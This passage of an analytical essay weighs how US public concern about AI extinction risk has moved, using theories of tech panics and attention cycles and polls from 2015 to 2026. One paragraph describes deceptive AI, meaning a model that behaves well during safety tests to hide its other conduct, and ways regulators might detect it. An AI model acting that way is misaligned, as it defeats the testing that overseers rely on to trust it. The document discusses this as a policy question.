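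But mistaken fears about bicycles are a poor guide to AI, because people feared such different things. Victorians who believed that train journeys caused "railway madness" had experts, alarming newspaper stories and a scientific-sounding theory on their side, which fits Grady and Castro's pattern. They feared harm to passengers, though, not human extinction.

*AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes nuclear weapons as the only technology so far that could cause an existential catastrophe. A war fought with thousands of them would have killed hundreds of millions of people, and governments reduced the risk by dismantling weapons. Although the paper describes today's other catastrophes as imaginary, its nuclear example shows that a fear of mass death from a new technology can be well founded, and that governments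 can lower such a risk by acting on it.

A fairer test of the cycle would include every past prediction that a technology would cause a catastrophe, whether or not it came true, and a record of whether the people building the technology shared the fear. Few inventors of the phonograph can have expected it to kill anyone, but the heads of three leading AI companies signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Andreessen answered that some builders exaggerate the danger to make their work seem important, and that people should watch what they do rather than what they say. That is a fair reason to discount their warnings, but it doesn't show that AI is similar to the phonograph.

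### Barnett's forecast of growing fear and stricter rules

Matthew Barnett was optimistic, though he didn't expect people to stop worrying. In a November 2023 essay, he criticised people who feared AI, including Hobbhahn, for assuming in their scenarios that humanity would pay little attention. He thought this assumption made most sense in older stories, such as Yudkowsky's, in which a small team builds a powerful AI in a basement and it takes over within weeks or hours. Nobody would regulate something that had no visible effect until it was too late. By 2023, however, AI was already a mass-market product.

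Barnett pointed to President Biden's executive order on AI, the British government's AI safety summit, a hearing in Congress, the one-sentence statement on extinction and the open letter calling for a pause, all of which happened while AI was still fairly harmless and its economic effects were tiny. He thought it would be odd for society to give this much attention to a weak technology and then ignore a far stronger one. The timing also suggested to him that improvements in chatbots had caused the response more than any campaign by effective altruists, whose movement included many of the pessimists.

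He gave three reasons to expect the response to be serious:

- People think ahead, and often rely on the advice of well-informed experts.
- AI will improve continuously and noticeably over years, so researchers will have time to demonstrate how individual models fail and to study the failures.
- Not being killed by AI is a natural thing for people to care about.

The second reason matters most. If AI improved slowly enough for people to see each failure coming, even a careless government could learn from small accidents. But neither expert advice nor public concern would have time to work if the first serious failure left no chance to recover. Barnett considered a sudden jump in AI's abilities very unlikely.

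He predicted that governments would adopt broad safety rules as companies released more powerful systems, and that the rules would become stricter and wider alongside "popular, growing fears about losing control of the technology". Grady and Castro, by contrast, expected fear to shrink and told legislators to wait until it had.

Some pessimists doubted that regulators would ever deal with deceptive AI, meaning a model that behaves well during safety tests to hide what it would do otherwise. Barnett estimated a 60 to 90% chance that the United States would adopt rules before 2035 with sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models. Testers might, for example, put a model in a simulated situation, use a second model as a lie detector, or alter the model's internal settings to make it "drunk" and then interrogate it. He wrote out the conditions as a question on Manifold,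 a prediction market website, so that others could bet on it.

He did not claim that such tests would always work. If deception proved very hard to detect, he expected researchers to produce evidence of this and regulators to adjust. He admitted that the technical problem might be so hard that no normal amount of regulation would be enough, though he saw no strong evidence that it was.

A pessimist might give the same event a 20% chance, compared with Barnett's 60% to 90%. If the United States adopts the rules, that outcome would be 3 to 4.5 times as likely on Barnett's view as on the pessimist's (0.6 ÷ 0.2 and 0.9 ÷ 0.2). If 2035 arrives without them, that outcome would be 2 to 8 times as likely on the pessimist's view (0.8 ÷ 0.4 and 0.8 ÷ 0.1). Either outcome would be evidence but wouldn't settle the matter alone, and the rules could be adopted for reasons unrelated to public fear.

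Barnett's worry was bad regulation. His example was the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which Congress passed with strong support from both parties. The law made it illegal to bypass the digital locks on copyrighted works, even for people who weren't infringing copyright, and some critics say it discouraged research on cryptography. He therefore recommended cautious policymaking guided by experts over broad campaigns to alarm the public. MIRI's communications strategy, published six months later, was nearly the opposite, although Barnett and MIRI both started from the observation that people had taken the risk more seriously than expected.

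Several readers agreed with him, and one was surprised by how little politicians had made AI safety a partisan issue up to that point. But his evidence was vulnerable to partisan politics. A president can revoke an executive order, and Donald Trump revoked Biden's in January 2025. The summit, the hearing and the open letters were not binding. They showed that powerful people were paying attention in 2023, which undercut the assumption that humanity would be inattentive but did not establish that strict rules would follow.

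### What the polls should show

Grady and Castro's forecast is the easiest to check. In May 2023 they thought the panic was approaching its peak, and they expected fear to decline once the public adopted the technology. ChatGPT had already reached 100 million users within two months of its release. If they were right, polls that repeat the same question to similar samples should show worry peaking fairly soon after their report and then falling by more than sampling error. Comparing people who use AI with people who don't is a weaker test, because those who dislike AI may avoid it. Following the same people to see whether their worry falls after they start using AI would be more informative.

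Grady and Castro set no time limit on their cycle, so a defender could argue that the peak has yet to come. They date the height of the panic over novels to between 1863 and 1897, some four centuries after Gutenberg. But the longer worry grows alongside use, the weaker the case that familiarity reduces it, and legislators can't use a cycle with no time limit to judge how long to wait.

Testing Altman's claim requires a different kind of poll question, such as whether people still find AI strange or surprising. Most people could call AI ordinary and also be very worried about it without contradicting what he wrote. Andreessen's essay suggests an even looser forecast, that alarm about AI will come in waves, which a single poll can't confirm or refute.

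If Barnett is right, worry about AI should rise as it improves, particularly worry about losing control of it, and most people should support rules even when a question mentions the drawbacks. Falling worry would count against him, even if Congress passed a strict law. Only 1% of people name technology as the country's main problem, but this counts less against his forecast, because he expected governments to listen to experts and did not need voters to rank AI first. It does make the forecast depend more on the experts, because politicians risk little by ignoring a concern that few people vote on.

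## Two later views of the polls: weak concern or an unorganised majority

Most Americans have told pollsters since 2023 that AI worries them, and the debate is now about how to interpret that worry. On one reading it is weak. People express it because a pollster asked, and it has little effect on them afterwards. On the other reading it is a real majority opinion that has had little political effect so far, because the people who hold it are unorganised or because nothing has yet pushed them to act. The 73% who told Quinnipiac they were concerned and the 1% in Gallup's table fit either reading.

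### Answers without settled opinions

The best case for weak concern comes from three scholars who were not writing about AI. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse published an analysis of interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions several times over four years. On a typical question, only about thirteen people in twenty took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the ten in twenty expected if everyone had chosen a side at random.

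Converse proposed that some people have a settled opinion and give it every time, while the rest have none and answer more or less at random. This model fitted one question almost perfectly, the one about whether government or private business should handle things like housing and electric power. If *s* is the share of people with a settled opinion, and everyone else is equally likely to pick either side, the share who take the same side twice is

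*s* + (1 − *s*)/2

For thirteen in twenty, or 65%, *s* comes to 30%. On a typical question, then, perhaps three people in ten meant what they said.

Converse also found that people's answers were less stable on subjects far from their own lives, such as foreign policy, than on closer ones, such as jobs. Human extinction is remote from most people's lives, so if the pattern holds for AI, opinions about losing jobs to it should be firmer than opinions about extinction, even where the two get similar percentages in a poll.

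The model doesn't easily produce a majority as large as Quinnipiac's, though. If 30% of people have a settled opinion and all of them are worried, the other 70%, answering by coin toss, add 35 points, for a total of 65%. To reach 73%, at least 46% of the public would have to be both settled and worried. Someone who thinks the concern is weak can reply that people without an opinion don't split evenly, because a question about threats to human survival prompts them to answer "concerned". If that bias is strong enough, all of the 73% could come from people with no opinion, so the total doesn't show how many are really concerned.

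People who have no opinion today can still form one quickly. Converse pointed to the 1960 election, when almost the whole country learned that the Democratic candidate, John F. Kennedy, was Catholic. This affected the votes of even the least politically informed Protestants and Catholics. Most political information is harder to pass on, and so are most arguments about AI, but a claim like "the company replaced its staff with AI" is about as simple as the fact that Kennedy was Catholic.

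George Bishop, a political scientist, tested the same weakness in polls by asking whether to repeal the Public Affairs Act of 1975, a law that did not exist. A third of respondents gave a firm opinion, according to *Vanity Fair* (2019), a notice on the website of the University of Cincinnati, where he worked. Bishop called these answers pseudo-opinions. HuffPost reports that in one of his experiments, 4% gave an opinion when interviewers let them say they hadn't thought much about the issue, and 24% did when interviewers didn't offer that option.

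During Barack Obama's presidency, HuffPost and the polling firm YouGov asked about the invented law again and added party labels. When the question said that Obama wanted to repeal it, 39% of Republicans disagreed, compared with 3% of Democrats. When it said that Republicans in Congress wanted to repeal it, 28% of Democrats disagreed, compared with 4% of Republicans. If one party made fear of AI its cause, some of the other party's supporters who now call themselves worried might change their answer for that reason alone.

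The people who give pseudo-opinions aren't always the least engaged. *Fictitious issues revisited*, a study of the British public, found that people who said they were interested in politics were more likely to give an opinion on an invented policy, while people who knew more about politics were less likely to. The researchers concluded that respondents guess what the question is about and answer that, rather than answering at random as Converse had thought. People asked about extinction from AI might likewise be giving sincere views on technology companies or a film, which would tell the pollster little about their views on extinction.

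Bishop's experiments are a weaker guide to AI than they first appear, because they asked about obscure or invented laws, whereas people have read about AI and used it. Also, only 20 to 40% of respondents gave opinions on those laws, so the experiments explain how a poll can inflate a majority better than how it could create one. When Blue Rose Research (2026), an American polling firm, asked 6,594 people about the pace of AI in March, it offered "not sure" as an answer. Only 15% chose it, and a 57% majority still said that AI was moving too fast, though "not sure" is a less inviting option than the one Bishop offered.

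The same survey also gives some support to the view that concern is weak. Respondents split 44% to 41% between optimism and pessimism about AI's future, so many of those who wanted it to slow down must have been optimistic or undecided. Adults under 35 were more optimistic than those over 65, but in the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll seven months later, the youngest adults were the most likely to call AI bad for society. If opinions vary this much with the question and the month, they may not be settled. The reversal is weak evidence of this, though, because the July break-ins happened between the two polls and Blue Rose Research used online panels, which can be unreliable for young adults.

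### Attention that rises and falls

Even a sincere worry can fade. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, described what he called the issue-attention cycle, in which a domestic problem leaps to prominence, stays there briefly and then sinks from view, largely unsolved. Anthony Downs divided the cycle into five stages:

1. Experts are alarmed about a problem, but the public pays little attention.
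2. A dramatic event alarms the public, which is also confident that society can fix the problem quickly.
3. People realise that a solution would be expensive, and that millions benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem.
4. Interest declines. Some people are discouraged, some are bored, and others find the subject so threatening that they avoid thinking about it.
5. The problem gets less attention, with occasional revivals, though the agencies and programmes created at the peak usually survive.

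Unlike in Grady and Castro's tech panic cycle, the harms here continue, but the public tires of them and moves on. If polls found that worry about AI was falling, that alone would not show whether AI had become safer.

Downs thought that problems go through the cycle when they directly hurt only a minority, usually under 15% of the population, and many other people benefit from what causes them. Job losses from AI could fit that description, since AI might displace one occupation at a time while everyone else enjoyed cheaper services. He added that such problems are not exciting in themselves, or no longer are. AI fits this condition worst, because companies release more capable models every few months, and each release or accident gives reporters something new to cover. Critics have objected more generally that Downs neglected the ways attention can last.

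Using Downs to predict that people will forget about AI has a bigger problem. Interest can only fall from a peak, and AI has not had one so far in answers to Gallup's open-ended question. Thingfinder's *Issue-attention cycle* (2018), a blog post that reproduces much of Downs's article, notes that in Gallup's results the economy is always a concern while most other issues come and go. Experts are alarmed about AI but few voters name it, so it seems closest to Downs's first stage, which is followed by a sudden surge of attention.

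Even a short surge of concern might be enough to change the law. Researchers who later compared Downs's cycle with the history of American government organisations found that official activity peaked when public concern was greatest or just after. So a year of intense public concern may achieve more than ten years of mild concern.

### A majority waiting for a trigger

The case for a real but dormant majority starts with a comparison to abortion. *Roe v. Wade*, a 1973 Supreme Court decision, protected the right to an abortion throughout the United States until the Court overturned it in June 2022. In the discussion of his magazine's poll, Jain said that ending *Roe* was already unpopular, but that surveys had not shown how badly it would hurt Republicans in the 2022 elections until it happened. The polls had correctly shown which side most people were on, but not how much they would care.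 Jain expected opinion on AI to follow a similar pattern.

The poll contained a hint of the same process. Voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two already most exposed to AI. Jain's colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that only a crisis would make AI matter more to voters. Jain said that anyone who claimed to know the political implications was lying.

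Suppose that Denise, the school bus driver, learns in August that her district will replace its drivers with self-driving buses. In October she tells Gallup that AI is the country's biggest problem, and she votes against the school board members who bought the buses. Her opinion of AI is the same as it was in the spring, but AI now affects her and she knows whom to blame.

Abortion had advantages as a political issue that AI lacks. Campaign groups had organised around it for decades, and the parties had taken opposite sides, so angry voters knew which candidates to vote against. The Court ended *Roe* on a single day, while job losses from AI might be spread over years and thousands of employers, with no single official responsible. An AI disaster severe enough to convince everyone of the danger might also leave nobody able to respond, whereas voters could respond to the end of *Roe* at the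 next election.

In *The Coming AI Backlash*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, Chris McGuire predicts that AI policy will be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election. He admits that most Americans would probably find this absurd, since AI played no part in the 2024 election. But he says the abilities of the best models have been doubling about every four months. At that rate they would double eight times in the 32 months or so before the election, so he estimates that they will be about 250 times as capable by then. He expects the resulting job losses, hacking, government surveillance and danger from engineered viruses to turn AI's existing unpopularity into political pressure.

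The weak step in McGuire's forecast is from capability to disruption. A model that scores 250 times higher on some measure of ability won't necessarily put 250 times as many people out of work, because employers take time to reorganise and some jobs depend on other things. The forecast also requires disruption to affect a great many voters personally before November 2028, and AI to concern voters more than prices, which affect everyone every week. One merit of the forecast is that it has a deadline. McGuire also argues against waiting until then, because the longer politicians put off regulation, the more likely they are to pass a bad law in a hurry after a crisis.

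If a trigger does come, it may have little to do with extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about extinction had the least in every demographic group. The paper suggests that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't connect the danger to themselves. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) similarly finds appeals to human dignity and authenticity philosophically sound but of limited use in politics, and proposes treating AI as a dispute between populists and institutions instead. Concern about extinction could therefore be weak in Converse's sense while concern about jobs is dormant.

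### A majority that doesn't know it is one

On LessWrong, a forum used by many people who fear AI catastrophe, one commenter argued that campaigners had already persuaded most people and now needed to show them that most others agreed. The commenter called this a problem of common knowledge, the game theory term for something that everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows. Until worried people realise that they are the majority, each may feel too odd to criticise AI companies in public, a problem they share with the students in Yudkowsky's smoky room.

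Surveys around the world have found that 89% of people want their governments to do more about climate change, yet people consistently underestimate how many others share their concern. The evidence on AI suggests, if anything, the opposite. Psychologists reported in 2026 that participants in a survey and three laboratory experiments underestimated how positively other people felt about AI. Those studies concerned willingness to use AI, not fear of catastrophe, and had only a few hundred participants each. But if people already assume that others dislike AI, telling them that they belong to a worried majority may not change much.

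Another user doubted the commenter's plan to stigmatise AI developers morally. This user was puzzled that the cause seemed to be "both a tiny minority and a majority at the same time", since 55% of Americans had agreed in one survey that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The user feared that attacking developers would lower the movement's status and make private sympathisers less willing to speak up. People also judge a danger by what experts think of it, and many AI experts work for AI companies.

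Another LessWrong post, *Our current big stupid*, blamed the campaigners. It said that people who feared AI had spent 2013 to 2023 studying how to build safe AI, had considered it gauche to ask governments to ban the dangerous kind, and were unprepared when the public turned out to be fairly receptive to regulation. The post predicted that this would happen again on a larger scale. If, say, another 1% of the population lost their jobs every month, 40% of people might come to believe that AI could take over. Campaigners would need a workable plan by then, and the post suggested studying the supply chain for AI chips so that governments could control chip factories as they control uranium enrichment.

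One reader objected that broad agreement about keeping one another safe in the pandemic soon split along party lines, and expected the same of AI. Another thought that any ban would only delay dangerous AI. A third cited a study of American politics in which average citizens' preferences had almost no effect on which policies the government adopted, while economic elites' preferences had a large effect. If that is right, 40% agreement would achieve little by itself. But the study's model explained only about 7% of the variation in which policies passed, so it is weak evidence about what a large and frightened minority could do.

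### Evidence that would separate the readings

Interviewing the same people twice would be the most direct test of Converse's explanation. If nobody had a settled opinion and each person had a 73% chance of answering "concerned" in each interview, about 61% would give the same answer both times (0.73² + 0.27²). If 90% did, random answering of this kind would not explain that consistency.

Asking harder questions is a cheaper way to test the same thing. If a question mentions the cost of regulation, puts the opposing case fairly or offers "haven't thought much about this" as an answer, a settled majority should shrink only a little, while pseudo-opinions should mostly disappear. Adding party labels would also help, because a majority that splits when a question mentions the president was not very firm.

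A rise from 1% to 5% on Gallup's open-ended question, between two samples of a thousand people, would be well outside sampling error, which is about 1.5 points on the difference before weighting. It would suggest that a dormant majority was becoming active. Downs would expect the figure to fall again within a year or two. If it stayed up, or if each new incident raised it from a higher starting point, public concern about AI would be more like concern about the economy than concern about the issues he had in mind.

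Votes are the hardest test to run, because people who believe in a dormant majority can always explain a disappointing election by saying the trigger hasn't come yet. They need to say in advance what would count as a trigger and by when. McGuire's date helps, and since he cites Gallup's list as evidence that AI didn't yet matter, the same list in autumn 2028 would be a fair test of his prediction. Before then, researchers could compare similar districts and check whether candidates who promise to regulate AI gain more votes where a large employer has replaced workers with AI than where none has.

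## Did people dismiss the risk of extinction?

Few Americans have told pollsters that extinction from AI is impossible, which is what people who find the idea absurd should be willing to say. In April 2023, 10% of adult citizens told YouGov that it was impossible for AI to cause the end of the human race. In June 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked people for the percentage chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and estimated that 13% of adults would say zero. In a September 2026 Politico poll on the risk that AI would destroy humanity, 7% saw no threat and another 15% saw a very small risk, according to 72news.ru's *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом*, a Russian news report.

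Many people who think extinction is possible think it is unlikely or don't worry about it. Poll results therefore range from 9% to 86%, depending on whether pollsters asked if a catastrophe could happen, if it worried people, how likely it was, or if preventing it should be a priority.

### How many people said they were worried

In April 2015, years before ChatGPT, Monmouth University asked 1,005 adults how worried they were that machines with AI "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race", and 44% were very or somewhat worried. Monmouth University Poll (2023) put the same question to 805 adults by telephone between 26 and 30 January 2023, and the share had risen to 55%. The 2023 poll had a margin of error of ±5.7 points. Even if the 2015 margin was as wide, the margin on the difference would be about 8 points, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the 11-point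 rise.

The share of Americans who were "not at all worried" that AI could threaten humanity's existence fell from 27% in 2015 to 16% in 2023. Their views of AI in general did not become more negative over that period. The share who expected it to do more harm than good went from 42% to 41%, and answers about jobs and quality of life also barely changed.

On 3 April 2023, less than two weeks after the open letter asking for a pause in AI development, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were about the possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". It found that 46% were very or somewhat concerned, 40% were not, and 13% weren't sure. But the poll had just asked them about a pause, in a question that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", which could have alarmed them.

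After criticism on social media and in the press, YouGov polled another 1,000 adult citizens between 7 and 11 April. This second poll moved the pause question to the end, listed AI among nine possible causes of extinction, and asked how likely each one was before asking about concern. Respondents who called a cause impossible skipped the concern question. Again, 46% were concerned about AI, so the earlier questions probably did not cause the first result.

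The list also gave a rough idea of how readily people say they are concerned. A quarter were concerned that an alien invasion would end humanity, and one in ten were concerned about all nine causes. AI ranked fifth, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%).

Naming a cause seems to raise concern. Before seeing the list of causes, only 43% were concerned about the end of the human race from any cause, although anyone concerned that nuclear weapons will end the human race should be included in that figure. In another survey, 41% told YouGov that they were concerned about "a technology" ending the human race, which includes both AI and nuclear weapons. The 46% is therefore probably a little higher than the share of people who would have raised the subject themselves.

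80,000 Hours' *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought* responded to these results from the pessimists' side. 80,000 Hours is a non-profit that gives career advice to people who want to reduce such risks. It considered some of the public's fears plausible and others, such as alien invasion and infertility, implausible.

Concern then fell for a while. In November 2023, 43% of 1,989 adults told YouGov (2023) that they were concerned, and 47% said they were not. MarketingProfs, a marketing website, reported that the concerned share was down to 36% in a poll that ended on 3 December 2024. It was 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June, according to YouGov (2025), and 45% in a YouGov (2026) poll of 1,099 adult citizens that ended on 2 April 2026.

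As the contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum had feared, concern fell ten points by the end of 2024, after warnings had come and no catastrophe had followed. But it returned to almost its earlier level within sixteen months, before the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026.

YouGov never found a majority concerned, while Monmouth did, but the difference may come from the answer options. YouGov's respondents could choose "not sure", and 18% did so in 2026. Monmouth's interviewers recorded "don't know" only if people volunteered it, and almost nobody did. Excluding those who were not sure, 54% of YouGov's 2026 respondents were concerned, close to Monmouth's 55%.

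The 73% in the Quinnipiac University Poll of September 2026 is much higher than either. Quinnipiac asked whether future AI could threaten human survival, which is a weaker claim than that AI will end the human race, and it asked after the break-ins. The wording and the timing could each have raised the figure, and a single poll can't separate their effects.

The polls also differ on which age group worries most. In Monmouth's poll, 61% of people aged 55 and over were worried, compared with 46% of those under 35. Ten weeks later, YouGov found that 60% of adults under 30 were concerned, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. Monmouth telephoned a random sample, while YouGov used an opt-in panel, and such panels are less reliable for young adults. Neither poll is strong evidence that worry about extinction from AI is concentrated among the young or the old.

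### How many people thought extinction likely

In the second YouGov poll of April 2023, 44% said AI was very or somewhat likely to end the human race. That question had no time limit, and YouGov had just asked people about the chances of humanity ending within periods of up to a million years. Someone could have thought AI likely to end humanity in the distant future without expecting any danger to their grandchildren.

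The same month, Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 American adults how likely AI was to cause extinction within 10 years and within 50 years. It recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, and used a statistical model to estimate what the whole adult population would say. It estimated that 9% of adults thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. The most common answer to both questions was "not at all likely".

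Rethink Priorities also doubted that "concerned" meant the same thing to everyone. Some people might have been reporting how likely they thought extinction was, others how terrible it would be, and others how anxious they felt. It therefore asked how much people worried in their daily lives about any negative effects of AI, and estimated that 72% worried only a little or not at all. In June, a few days after the Center for AI Safety published its statement about extinction, the figure was 68%.

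Recent polls have found that a larger share of people see a serious chance of extinction. Public First, a London research firm, surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico on 13–15 September 2026. Rowland reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Together these groups made up 63% of respondents, with 61% among people who had voted for the Republican candidate in 2024 and 72% among those who had voted for the Democrat. In *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?*, the American political news site Talking Points Memo took the 63% as a sign of how deeply people dislike AI, but cautioned that majority opinion is a poor guide to whether AI will kill everyone.

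In October 2025, YouGov interviewed 1,770 adults for Yahoo, and some of their answers seem to conflict. Android Central (2025) summarized the poll as finding that most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day, but 61% of respondents thought it likely that AI would keep improving without ever surpassing human intelligence. If more than half expected destruction, at least one person in ten must have called both outcomes likely. These respondents may have meant that people would use a less intelligent AI as a weapon, or they may have called any outcome they read likely.

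### How many people wanted to make it a priority

Pollsters asked whether people agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement, which called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. In Rethink Priorities' poll of 2,407 adults on 2 and 3 June 2023, an estimated 59% agreed and 26% disagreed. A month later, 70% of 1,001 voters agreed in a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules on AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) gives the details of the YouGov poll.

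The gap between the two polls may be smaller than it looks. Rethink Priorities offered a neutral answer, which 12% chose. Among those who took a side, 69% agreed. If the AI Policy Institute's poll offered no neutral answer, this could explain nearly all of the difference.

Both polls asked people to agree or disagree with a statement, a format that encourages agreement, and a statement signed by famous scientists is hard to oppose. Rethink Priorities pointed out that people who agreed with the statement might not support any particular policy to carry it out. People could also agree without thinking extinction likely, as long as they thought the chance was large enough to be worth reducing.

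| What the pollster asked | Poll and date | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could it happen? | AI Policy Institute, 2023 | US voters | 86% said AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe; 76% said it could eventually threaten humanity's existence |
| | YouGov, 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 adult citizens | 10% said AI could not possibly end the human race |
| Does it worry you? | Monmouth University Poll, 26–30 January 2023 | 805 adults | 55% very or somewhat worried about a threat to humanity's existence (44% in 2015) |
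| | YouGov, 3 April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 46% very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race |
| | YouGov, 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 adult citizens | 46%, same question after changes to the rest of the poll |
| | YouGov, 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | 43%, same question |
| | YouGov, 27 November–3 December 2024, in MarketingProfs | 1,110 adults | 36%, same question |
| | YouGov, 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens | 43%, same question |
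| | YouGov, 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens | 45%, same question |
| | Quinnipiac University Poll, published 30 September 2026 | US adults | 73% very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival |
| How likely is it? | YouGov, 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 adult citizens | 44% very or somewhat likely, with no time limit |
| | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 2,444 adults | 9% at least moderately likely within 10 years; 22% within 50 years |
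| | Rethink Priorities, 2–3 June 2023 | 2,407 adults | Chance by 2100: median 15%, mean 26% |
| | Yahoo/YouGov, 23–27 October 2025, in Android Central | 1,770 adults | Most expected AI to destroy humanity one day |
| | Politico/Public First, 13–15 September 2026, in Rowland | 2,064 adults | 17% almost certain, 20% significant risk, 26% moderate risk |
| | ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, 9–13 October 2026 | US adults | 33% high risk |
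| Should it be a priority? | Rethink Priorities, 2–3 June 2023 | 2,407 adults | 59% agreed, 26% disagreed |
| | AI Policy Institute, July 2023 | 1,001 voters | 70% agreed |

### Why 76% and 27% do not conflict

The AI Policy Institute found that 76% of voters thought AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence, but that figure includes people who think the chance is small. In *The Argument*'s poll, 27% called extinction likely.

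In Rethink Priorities' June 2023 poll, one set of opinions produced both kinds of result. The most common answer for the chance of extinction by 2100 was about 1%. Half the population would have given a figure below 15%, but a minority gave very high ones, which raised the mean to 26%.

Suppose ten people put the chance of human extinction from AI at 0, 1, 1, 5, 10, 20, 30, 40, 60 and 90%. Their median is 15% and their mean is about 26%, the same as in Rethink Priorities' estimates. Nine of the ten think that AI could cause human extinction, but only two think it more likely than not. If a pollster asks whether they are concerned, the seven who said 5% or more might say yes. A newspaper could truthfully report that 90%, 70% or 20% of this group fear extinction from AI.

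Rethink Priorities warned that people who give a percentage may not understand what it implies, and that their answers might change with the options offered. A person who says 1% may mean "almost certainly not" and might say one in a million if the survey made that easy. The averages are therefore a poor estimate of what the public believes, but the spread of answers shows why so many more people say yes to a question containing "could" than to one containing "likely".

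### What people answered when nobody mentioned AI

The pessimists' best evidence comes from a question that doesn't name AI. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that raises public awareness of extinction risks, asked people to list three events that "could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years", with the most probable first. It counted answers such as "robots" or "computers" as mentions of AI, but not "technology". In December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, about 7% mentioned AI. The rest typically named climate change, an asteroid strike or a pandemic.

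The question came from a study of 500 American and Dutch participants, which Otto (2023) described for the Existential Risk Observatory in *Paper Summary*. The Observatory's comparisons over time use only Americans, about 300 per survey, recruited through Prolific. When it repeated the question with 350 Americans in April 2023, 12% mentioned AI. The Observatory suggested that news coverage of ChatGPT had caused the increase.

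A low figure on this question doesn't mean that people found the idea absurd, because someone who thought AI the fourth most likely cause of extinction, after nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic, would leave it off a list of three. AI ranked close to that in April 2023, when YouGov's respondents placed it fifth by concern. The same month, Rethink Priorities asked people to pick the single most likely cause from a list, and an estimated 4% picked AI, against 42% for nuclear war. The pessimists could fairly conclude that extinction from AI was not on most people's minds.

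The risk has since become more familiar. The share who mentioned AI was 15% in April 2024, and Otto reported 24% in December 2025. After the AI incidents of summer 2026, Existential Risk Observatory reported 34%, almost five times the share in the first survey. A collection of polls by the campaign group PauseAI lists the Observatory's figure for the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, 19%, next to the American 15%.

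With 300 people in each survey, the sampling error on the difference between two results is about 5 points for shares near 15% and about 7 points for shares nearer 30%. The rise from 12% to 15% could easily be chance. The later rises of 9 and 10 points probably reflect real changes, at least among the kind of people who use Prolific. The Observatory called its method rough because some participants didn't take the questions seriously, and said the 34% was not very meaningful by itself.

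The makeup of Prolific's users may matter more than the sample size. Peter Wildeford, a commenter on Otto's summary, warned that they were "quite liberal and quite educated", and that 74% had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. In 2023 this would not have mattered much, since 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. But according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* (2026), 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives are now concerned. If unprompted mentions of AI followed the same pattern, an unweighted sample with too many liberals would exaggerate how fast awareness has grown nationally.

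### What hearing the argument does

If people found the argument that AI could cause human extinction ridiculous, hearing it should not make them take the danger more seriously. Participants in the Observatory's first study estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, both before and after seeing one news article or video about the danger. Their average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. About 40% of participants also added AI to their list of three possible causes of extinction, or moved it higher.

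The follow-up in April 2023 used seven articles and videos, each shown to 50 Americans. All seven raised the average estimate, by about 4 to 11 points, and the largest increase followed Yudkowsky's article in TIME. Concern about the risk, on a scale from 0 to 10, rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points. Those from outlets that participants trusted tended to have more effect, but with only 50 people for each item, the differences between items are uncertain.

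These studies exaggerate what a news story would do in ordinary life. They had no comparison group that read about something else, and participants answered the second set of questions straight after reading or watching. Most would have guessed what the researchers were interested in. The Observatory didn't check whether the new estimates lasted, though Otto cited earlier research in which about half of such effects lasted.

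Kestin and Soares surveyed a live audience at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a 13-minute talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a physicist at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that AI trained on human writing might find human values easier to understand. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

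Before and after the event, attendees chose a range for the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", assuming that companies developed it largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both surveys. Their median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%. Using the midpoint of each range, the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89, 54 didn't change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

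The people who knew least changed most:

| Earlier familiarity with the argument | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Self-described experts | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Only two experts (20%) lowered their estimates, so that result could easily be chance. The newcomers' result is harder to dismiss, but it may partly reflect a wish to agree with a speaker they had just heard. The surveys were anonymous, which would have reduced that pressure. Forty people answered only the first survey. If people annoyed by the talk were more likely to skip the second, the average change would look larger than it was.

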